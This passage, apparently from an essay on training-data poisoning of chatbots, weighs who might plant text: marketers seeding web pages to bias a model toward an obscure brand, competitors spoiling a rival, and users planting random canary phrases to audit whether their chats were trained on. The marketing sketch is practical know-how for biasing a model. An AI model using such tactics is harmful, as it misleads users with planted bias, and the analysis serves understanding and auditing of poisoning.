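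**Marketers** would gain from even a small bias. Banerjee and Aarne's argument about criminals applies less well to them, because it assumes a technically difficult attack with an uncertain profit, and anyone can praise Larkfield pencils in a chat. But marketers, too, would do better to publish on the web. Hardly anyone has written about a brand that obscure, so a few pages could make up most of what a chatbot finds when it searches for it. The company can see within days whether the pages work, and change them if they don't.

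**Competitors** could try to spoil a rival's product. Bursztein found a black-market post about using Google's reporting systems to take out a competitor, so the motive exists in other industries. Rival AI developers have the means, as the campaigns to copy Claude showed, but a company that hopes to keep copying a model has a reason not to damage it, because the poison could end up in its own training data. Other rivals would have to weigh an uncertain effect against the legal and commercial risk of getting caught.

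**Users who mark their text** would plant something harmless to find out whether a developer had trained on it. A chat user who had opted out of training, for example, might want to check that the company had complied. Website owners have a similar interest, and *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes research on data watermarks that would let them detect training on their content.

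Such a user could invent 100 equally odd phrases, pick one at random and use it in chats. If the chats had no effect on a later model, there would be only a 1% chance of it giving that phrase a higher probability than the other 99. The model wouldn't have to output the phrase, so the test might need fewer copies of it in the training data than changing the model's behaviour would. However, the test requires access to the model's probabilities, which chatbot apps don't normally show, and a negative result wouldn't prove that the developer had left the chats out of training.

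*Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) describes another kind of audit, which lets data owners check whether someone has fine-tuned a model on their data without permission. The researchers tested it on public and synthetic data and warn that the same technique could expose private information. Unlike the other groups, people who run these audits would want to publish their findings, so they may well provide the first public evidence that one person's chats left a trace in a commercial model.
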